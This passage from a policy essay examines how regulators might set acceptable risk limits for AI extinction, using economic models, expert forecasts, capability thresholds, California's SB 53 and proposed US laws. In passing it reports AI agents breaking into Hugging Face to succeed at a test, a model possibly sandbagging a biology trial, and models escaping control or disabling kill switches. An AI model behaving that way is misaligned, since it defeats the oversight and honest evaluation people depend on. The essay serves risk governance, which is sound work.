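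If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and the ratio rises slowly. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however rich people become. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, they should accept only a 2% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the target ratio falls to 5 and the actual ratio is already 6.

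In a second version of the model, society makes a single choice about whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk comes at once. Jones calculated the highest chance of extinction worth taking for several possible rewards:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

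For people with a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes the risk of extinction they could rationally accept. The prospect of longer life raises it a great deal, because extinction would also take away years of life. Someone who expects AI to double the human lifespan could rationally accept a risk of more than one in four.

Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption, a γ of 2 and no gain in lifespan, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. Nearly everyone now alive would probably refuse that gamble, which makes the model hard to use as a guide for regulators.

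The acceptable risk also depends on how a model treats population. Splitting Infinity's *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* lets AI change how fast the population grows and tries several ways of valuing a larger population. The resulting acceptable risk ranges from 8% to 52%. The post also points out that a society that repeatedly accepts such a risk will destroy itself. If people took a 30% chance of extinction five times, they would have only a 17% chance of surviving.

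Jones did not intend any of these figures as a safety limit, and calls the 1% and 2% yearly risks "completely made up". The model leaves out the option of waiting until researchers make AI safer, which could be better than either adopting it now or giving it up. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. The size of the population cancels out of the equations, as it does in a limit on individual risk.

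Even so, Jones's cautious answer of 2% is 20,000 times the one-in-a-million limit. One reason is that the Dutch limit assumes that people beside a factory get nothing in return for the risk, while everyone in Jones's model gets much richer. The other is that Jones imagines one planner choosing for everyone. In reality, a few companies would choose, and the people exposed would include many who never agreed to the gamble and might get little of the money. The model implies that poor people might accept more risk than rich people in return for growth, but nobody has asked poor people whether they would.

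### What experts think the risk is

Extinction estimates for AI are far above every limit extended from industrial safety. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a panel of AI experts forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median forecasts for two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the forecast is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the forecasts for the same dates are 1%, 5% and 10%. Some of the panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before so many people died, which is the smaller-harm argument again.

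That panel did not forecast extinction, but in 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers about it, in several wordings. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for extinction or something similar, and 10% for one wording. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination and other harms that AI already causes. They were objecting to the priorities of people who worry about extinction, which leaves open whether 5% is too high.

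A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that extinction is not their main concern. Both results can be right, because a researcher may think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

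Some people inside the leading companies give higher figures. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers such a disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

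Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that these percentages sound scientific but aren't based on data. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gives a figure of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". A regulator could not defend a rule in court by citing a survey of such estimates.

But even a wildly wrong guess can be on the right side of a limit. A 10% chance in a decade is about 1% a year, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million limit and nearly nine billion times the extended UK limit. The forecasting panel's lowest figure for 2100, 2%, is about 0.03% a year. If such a catastrophe killed only a tenth of the population, each person's average yearly risk would still be about 27 in a million, or 27 times the limit. The choice between the British and Dutch lines matters a lot in theory, but it makes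 no difference here, because the risk exceeds both unless the experts' estimates are too high by a factor of millions.

The estimates do not settle whether AI is worth the risk in Jones's model. The researchers' median estimate of 5% is almost exactly the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth if γ is 2, but it is too high if γ is 3. If AI also doubles lifespans, a 5% risk is acceptable for either value of γ.

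### Why no test can show a risk of one in a trillion

If a developer claimed to meet the extended UK limit, a regulator could not confirm it by testing. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, have a proposal for much larger risks. They observe that no major framework for AI regulation states an acceptable risk in numbers or explains how to check one. They want a public authority to set a maximum failure rate and the range of situations it covers. Statistical software would then estimate a model's failure rate by making small random changes to its inputs. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the software's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took under 16 minutes, while exact methods took hours.

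The method could work well for a car's automatic brakes, the main example. But it deliberately leaves out attacks by malicious people, and its results apply only to the situations the authority has listed. If an AI system did kill everyone, it would most likely do so in a situation nobody had listed. Brute-force testing is no better, because showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate per trial is below one in a trillion would take about three trillion trials without a failure.

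So the developer would have to rely on an argument, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters so much for tiny risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The true risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

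A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low for most arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Even then, retractions would only reflect errors that somebody noticed. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that lives depend on it. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

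A closer example is the European physicists' estimate that the Brookhaven collider had at most a 1 in 500 million chance a year of causing a disaster. The estimate took about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument did have a gap. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. That meets the extended UK limit, but the correction depends on a complicated model of how planets form, which could be wrong.

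*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a CERN physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would make a dangerous black hole. No one has ever produced an argument with that small a chance of being wrong, so we can infer almost nothing about the actual risk from the figure.

Several independent arguments can justify a much lower estimate of risk than one can. The best safety study of the collider had three: black holes should evaporate, any that did not should keep an electric charge that makes them harmless, and stars that cosmic rays have hit for billions of years are still there. If each argument independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. If disaster then had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the total risk would be one in a trillion, just within the extended UK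 limit. Meeting the Dutch limit in the same way would take seven independent arguments. But independent arguments are hard to find. The first two here both depend on physicists' current understanding, so a single mistake in it could invalidate both.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could equally mean the risk is lower than the report says. Ord and colleagues reply that when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems equally dangerous. This reply works for pencils and probably for most of daily life, but not for advanced AI, because people can describe how AI might cause a catastrophe.

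Arguments about AI safety are also much less mature than those in physics. Developers and government institutes have begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators have used safety cases since 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns that those for AI could become "paper safety", documents that merely approve what a company has already decided to do. Many AI safety cases rely on tests that found nothing wrong with a finished model. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have to show that they made sound decisions from the first design onwards, because a plane that hasn't crashed in tests may still be unsafe.

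A regulator could deal with this by limiting how low a risk any single argument can establish. HSE did something similar with reactor software in 1992. If an AI regulator treated 1 in 10,000 as the lowest risk that one argument could support, a developer would need at least two independent arguments to claim a risk of 1 in 100 million. As a further check, Ord and colleagues suggest having one team of experts estimate the risk while another tries to show that it is real, with each team repeatedly criticising the other's work. These measures could make a limit of one in a million believable, but not one in a trillion.

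### Reducing the risk when the loss has no limit

Some regulators might prefer ALARP to a fixed number. ALARP does not work if they treat the loss as infinite, because no cost of reducing the risk could be grossly disproportionate. A developer would have to spend all its money on safety and then shut down, even if the remaining risk were one in a trillion trillion. Regulators also could not use the rule to decide which safety measure a developer should buy first, because every measure that reduced the risk at all would have the same infinite value.

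Like a judge or an analyst, the regulator would have to put a finite value on extinction. At the £1.7 million per life that the British nuclear industry has used, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be valued at about £14 quadrillion. A measure that cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth about £14 million a year. A developer would have to adopt it if it cost £20 million but could refuse if it cost £1 billion. A cut of one in a million would be worth £14 billion a year, so the developer might have to give up most of its profits to pay for it. Removing a 1% yearly risk would be worth £139 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A company posing that much risk should not continue operating, and the upper limit on tolerable risk should already have stopped it.

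Philosophers call a related worry Pascal's mugging, in which someone invents a disaster huge enough to justify any demand. *Big bang, low bar* considers whether its own principle invites this, and replies that the objection has little bearing on AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That reply is fair for estimates of 5% or 10%, but it would not help a regulator whose best estimate was one in a trillion. Such a regulator would do better to work on something else.

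### Ten developers under one limit

A limit on each company does not limit the total risk. If ten developers each legally run a one-in-a-million yearly risk of causing extinction, the total is about one in 100,000, or 82,000 expected deaths a year. With a hundred developers it would be one in 10,000, which is Britain's upper limit for the risk to a member of the public from a nuclear site.

Regulators can solve this by limiting the total risk first and then dividing it among the developers. If the total may not exceed one in a million, each of the ten developers gets one in 10 million. The total stays within the limit even if their risks are linked, for example because they all use the same flawed training method, since the chance that at least one of several disasters happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. If the risks are linked, the true total will be lower than that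 sum, so the rule is cautious.

The Dutch line for factories can be derived in the same way. TU Delft divides a national limit on deaths among the installations where an activity happens, and the result matches the Dutch line if there are about 1,000 of them. With ten installations, each could have a limit 100 times looser. For extinction, that would raise each developer's limit from 1.5 × 10⁻²³ to 1.5 × 10⁻²¹, which would still be impossible to check.

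Dividing a limit equally among companies would reward a company for splitting itself into several, so the regulator should give one share to each group of companies under common ownership. To make room for new developers, the regulator could hold some of the total in reserve or let them buy shares from existing developers. Trading would let a developer that found a cheap way to become safer sell the part of its share it no longer needed, but it would also give every developer a reason to understate its risk.

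Developers may also argue that the regulator should count only the risk they add to what others would do anyway. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing extinction, for a total risk of about 65%. If one of them stopped, the total would fall only to about 61%, so that developer could say it adds 4 percentage points instead of 10. If all ten said this, they would together account for only about 39 of the 65 percentage points, and no one would be responsible for the rest. A shared limit avoids this if each developer has to account for the full risk of its own work.

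Small risks add up over time, just as they do across companies. A total extinction risk of one in a million per year would add up to a 63% chance of extinction over a million years. This is less pressing than the risk over the next decade, but regulators could address it simply by lowering the permitted risk by 1% each year. The total over all future years would then never exceed 1 in 10,000.

A limit set by one country would not bind developers elsewhere. If three countries each allowed a total risk of one in a million, the world would face about three in a million, and a country with no limit could make the others' limits almost irrelevant. Governments would need to agree on a world total and each country's share of it, which would be at least as hard as dividing up cuts in carbon emissions. A government can measure a power station's emissions, but nobody can yet measure whether a developer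 is creating a risk of one in 10 million or a thousand times that, so most practical proposals limit what a model can do instead.

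## Triggers that can be measured: computation, capabilities and casualty counts

A regulator that cannot measure a risk can still limit something that usually rises with it. Police cannot measure each driver's chance of killing someone, so they measure speed. For AI, a regulator can measure the amount of computation used to train a model and what the model can do.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare three kinds of limit in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and give each a different job.

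| Threshold | What it limits | When someone can check it | What crossing it triggers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Before training starts | Closer scrutiny and basic precautions | Computation is a poor guide to danger |
| Capability | What the model can do | During and after training | Stronger safeguards, or a pause | Ability does not show how likely harm is |
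| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Whenever someone can estimate it | Ideally, the decision whether to go ahead | The estimates are unreliable |

### Computation as a first filter

Before training a model, developers know roughly how much computation it will need, because they have to reserve the chips. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. A compute threshold therefore lets a regulator identify the models that deserve attention before they are trained.

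The EU's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second would reach it in about 12 days of running continuously. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

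Small models can be dangerous too. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers made simple changes to a drug-discovery model. In under six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, including new ones predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. California's AI safety law would not cover such a model, however much computation went into it, because the law applies only to models designed for general use.

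A threshold on training computation also doesn't count the computation people use to run the model afterwards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which AI agents attacked a simulated corporate network. Letting the agents use 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59%, with no further training. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would use computation to decide which models to examine, but not to decide whether a developer may go ahead.

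### Capabilities as a trigger for safeguards

Developers test a model to see whether it has reached a capability threshold. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 could.

Crossing a threshold can lead a company to add safeguards. OpenAI did so in April 2026, when it rated GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, and it also set up a trusted-access programme. Anthropic had dropped cybersecurity from its thresholds in February. Its Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but that result triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, although the company could still choose to add safeguards.

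A company can also decide that its own wording is wrong. Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. As Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic conceded in April that, if this wording is taken at face value, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give such teams significant help. It called this a very literal reading that did not match the risks it had in mind, judged the model to be below the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but a limit does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it after a model has crossed it.

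Crossing even a well-written threshold shows only that harm is possible. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that the likelihood of harm also depends on outside factors, such as the threats a society faces. They also criticise the growing use of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, often a competitor's model. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the twentieth successor could be almost seven times as risky as the first model, even though every one passed. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021, avoids this problem.

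### Working back from an acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues suggest choosing an acceptable level of risk first and using it to set the capability threshold. A regulator or company would set a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm, then map how a model could contribute to that harm. It would use the map to work out how capable a model can be before the risk exceeds the limit.

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Suppose also that 20 people attempt one each year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding without the model. The model would reach the limit if it raised each person's chance to six in a million, so the capability threshold is the point at which it makes an attacker six times as likely to succeed. If safeguards kept 18 of the 20 from getting any help, the model could make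 the other two 51 times as likely to succeed before reaching the limit. Testers can look for such an effect by comparing how well volunteers do related tasks with and without the model's help.

This approach lets a regulator hold cyberattacks and pathogens to the same standard, because it can express both as expected deaths or money lost. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it has found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them.

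That caution still looks right two years later. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no agreement on what that means. Experts can at least guess how many people might attempt a biological attack, but nobody knows what the corresponding numbers would be for a model that escapes human control and resists being brought back under it. The calculation is therefore weakest for one of the main ways AI might cause extinction.

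### More than 50 casualties or a billion dollars

American states have avoided estimating probabilities by writing a level of severity into law and leaving the likelihood vague. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million.

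The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- more than $1,000,000,000 "in damage to, or loss of, property"

The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is escaping the control of its developer or user.

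The threshold of 50 people has no particular basis in the science of AI. An earlier draft of the Californian bill set it at more than 100, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figures as the final Californian law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country.

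In California, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This improves on sector regulation, which does not apply to a model until somebody sells it or puts it to work.

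The Illinois law goes further and is the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers will not need a framework or an audit until 2028.

The casualty figure in SB 53 does not by itself prevent a model's release. If a developer found that its model had a 10% chance of killing 51 people, the law would require it to publish a summary of that finding and follow its own framework. The law would forbid the release only if the framework did.

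The law may also let warning events go unreported. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July injured nobody. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Illinois bill shortens the deadline to 72 hours but uses the same definition, so it would speed up reports without covering more incidents.

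### Whether preventing 50 casualties also prevents extinction

A 50-casualty threshold is another limit on smaller harms, but developers have to apply it before anyone gets hurt. That removes one weakness of the smaller-harm argument, which depends on a small accident happening first. Under SB 53, a model that could help someone design a pathogen deadly to everyone would pose a catastrophic risk before anybody had made the pathogen.

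The definition covers most sudden forms of extinction, since a single incident that kills everyone meets the threshold of more than 50 deaths. It does not cover a collapse that builds up over many incidents, or one caused by twenty developers whose individual contributions look harmless. The word "material" could also exclude small chances of extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths is probably not material, and a developer might say the same about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, although that amounts to 8,200 expected deaths.

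Many safeguards work at both scales. If a model refuses to help with a poison that could kill a hundred people, it will probably also refuse to help with a pathogen that could kill millions. Better security makes it harder for criminals to steal a model, whatever they want it for.

But a developer that concentrates on the 50-casualty threshold can easily neglect the risk with the most expected deaths. Suppose that each year a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that kills 100 people and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. The expected deaths per year are 1 from the accident and 820 from extinction. Eliminating the accident risk would remove 99.999% of the chance of crossing the legal threshold, but only 1 of the 821 expected deaths.

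The two dangers also call for different kinds of protection. After an accident with 60 casualties, a developer can withdraw the model, find the fault and compensate the victims. A model that might permanently escape human control needs strong containment during training, and people must be able to shut it down without its cooperation. With pathogens, filters on a public chatbot mainly hinder novices. A team of experts trying to make something worse than any natural disease may have a legitimate reason to use the model, so a developer would need to vet its users and monitor what they do.

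### Leaving a margin of safety

Safeguards against extinction have to work the first time, which is a good reason to act well before a model becomes dangerous. Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend acting when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk instead of waiting for a severe one. They suggest an even lower threshold, about halfway to the ability of a human expert, for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take those back.

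They also suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of a test result's uncertainty range. If a test shows that a model makes attackers 20% more successful, give or take 15 percentage points, the true figure could be as high as 35%. A regulator with a limit of 30% should ask for a larger test before accepting the model.

Raman and colleagues' list of intolerable risks is much broader than California's. It includes a model that can copy itself or persistently deceive the people testing it, but also large-scale discrimination and job losses that leave many people destitute. This breadth helps with harms that build up gradually, which SB 53 leaves out, but it also makes the list vague. Raman and colleagues want different evaluators to reach the same verdict on a model, yet they define "substantial" only as "something greater than detectable".

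They defend imprecise limits, calling for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because waiting for better data could mean waiting until after a disaster. They also argue that companies should not set these limits alone. In a survey they cite, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set them, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses a limit.

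### A common minimum for every company

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' differing thresholds with a shared minimum that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they start from expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. They then adjust the result for how widely the developer releases the model. Vetted access adds less harm than public access, and a model that anyone can download may add even more.

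For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, though the figure could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

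Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and they are confident only that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. They also assume that AI does nothing to help defenders. The result doesn't show that the model meets California's definition, because the law concerns a single incident and the $68 billion is a yearly total from a huge number of attacks. About 73% of that total comes from common crimes such as phishing, so a developer that wanted to reduce expected harm would sensibly start with phishing, which is far from an existential risk.

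Their proposed minimum is a capability test that does not depend on these dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, given 100 million tokens and enough trials to rule out a zero success rate. No model managed this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. An auditor could repeat the test, and a company could not easily reinterpret the result. The proposal also includes higher thresholds for models that find software flaws or break into well-defended targets by themselves. These thresholds matter more now that leading models have passed the first one.

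The same method produced no usable minimum for biology. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, so the overall chance of success cannot exceed the chance of getting through the hardest stage. If only one attacker in 1,000 could turn a pathogen into a working weapon, perfect help with planning would not raise the chance of success above 1 in 1,000. Existing tests mostly measure planning and knowledge, where models already do very well. Nobody has a good standard test of how much AI helps with production and delivery.

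Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well as those without it. With Opus 4.5, the figure was 1.97, just under Anthropic's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful, which could be chance, or the model could have detected the trial and deliberately underperformed. There are also almost no sophisticated modern attacks to check the estimates against. The method therefore works best for cybercrime, which happens constantly and from which most victims recover, and worst for pathogens, which could kill far more people.

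### When AI speeds up AI research

Anterola and colleagues did not try to calculate the expected harm of automated AI research, because it injures nobody directly. They are concerned that much faster progress would make other risks from AI harder to control. If AI improved at five times its normal speed, a 21-month delay, like the one between the sinking of the *Titanic* and the new lifeboat rules, would allow almost nine years' worth of normal progress.

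The companies already had thresholds for this. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is roughly double the normal rate for a year. The two turn out to be equivalent if "several months" means three, because the extra progress is the same:

(5 − 1) × 3/12 = (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year of normal progress

Google DeepMind's threshold, progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", is broad enough to include the five-times rate. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose that every company adopt that rate, over at least three months, as a minimum.

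The index used to measure progress combines scores from many benchmarks. By Anthropic's figures, its best model's score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. That is about 44 points a year, or about 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year. This is well below the threshold of five times, but it still means about seven months of extra progress in under five months.

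A regulator can use this trigger without predicting how faster progress would lead to a disaster. But no one can measure the acceleration until the developer has built the much better model, and that model can then speed up the next round of research. A company could also postpone a release to stay under the limit, so auditors would need to see models it uses only internally.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

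A regulator could use an index of general ability to limit how capable AI becomes, as well as to detect when it is improving too fast. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

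Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, equivalent to choosing at random among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity. A developer can measure perplexity with little computation throughout the first stage of training, long before the model can carry out complicated tasks. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold doesn't capture.

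Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A developer might make a model worse at predicting the test passages without making it worse at writing software.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. That would be unfortunate, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mostly to succeed at a test.

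Perplexity would probably work better as an early filter, alongside computation, than as a limit on its own. No known perplexity value marks the point at which a model becomes able to escape its developer or help design a new pathogen. To set a limit, regulators would first need the capability tests that perplexity was supposed to replace.

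## Regulators with power to stop a dangerous technology

When a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, someone must decide whether the developer may continue. In California, the developer decides. Several proposals from late 2026 would give that decision to the US government, and the European Commission already has part of this power. Whether such a regulator could prevent an existential catastrophe depends on details such as who has to prove what and how many specialists the regulator can hire.

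### What the regulator would need

The regulator's mandate should explicitly include the risk of extinction. Officials who interpret an older law to cover it can expect a lawsuit, and they may lose if Congress never clearly authorised them to act. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, names catastrophic risk from AI but uses California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A regulator could fulfil that mandate by working only on accidents with 60 casualties. Adding a sentence that requires it to assess extinction risk separately would make that risk harder to neglect.

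The mandate also has to keep up with the technology. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the regulator may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending that decide which developers the law covers, but not lower them. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After four years, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 6 × 10²⁴, and the regulator would have no authority over the new model.

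A regulator needs to know about unreleased models. The July bill would make developers report any loss of control of a frontier model. California's law requires this only if the loss of control injures or kills someone, so the Hugging Face attack fits the federal definition much better. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But a company may keep quiet about an embarrassing incident, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious omission because a company's staff may be the only people who know about an incident.

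Someone also has to check what companies report. Under the proposal described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence and access to unredacted records at any time. The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a good reason to report problems, although the companies they assess would still be their customers.

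*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing government examiners inside AI companies, as the federal government does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have no customers to please, and would check each company's safeguards against a scale of hazard levels written by government scientists and security agencies. They could also ask about older events as easily as recent ones, whereas the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could study only the dates OpenAI had chosen.

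An order to stop a technology needs a physical means of stopping it as well as legal force. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A regulator would have to test the kill switch regularly, because AI agents that can take over a research cluster might also be able to disable it.

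A regulator can do very little without money and staff. A draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts more than its normal salary scale. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the July bill dropped both provisions. The bill gave nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and did not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's existing AI testing office, which had recently lost two prominent staff members. Even $100 million a year would be small beside the companies' budgets. To count as a "very large" developer under the bill, a company must spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, about 33 times what the draft authorised for the same length of time.

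### Who has to prove what

Often nobody will know whether a model is dangerous, so whether its developer can proceed will depend on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that must show its model is safe to get a licence cannot proceed if the evidence is inconclusive, but it can if the government has to prove in court that the model is dangerous.

The better rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it did, and *D* the loss from blocking a model that was actually safe. Blocking the model does less expected harm if

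p > D / (D + L)

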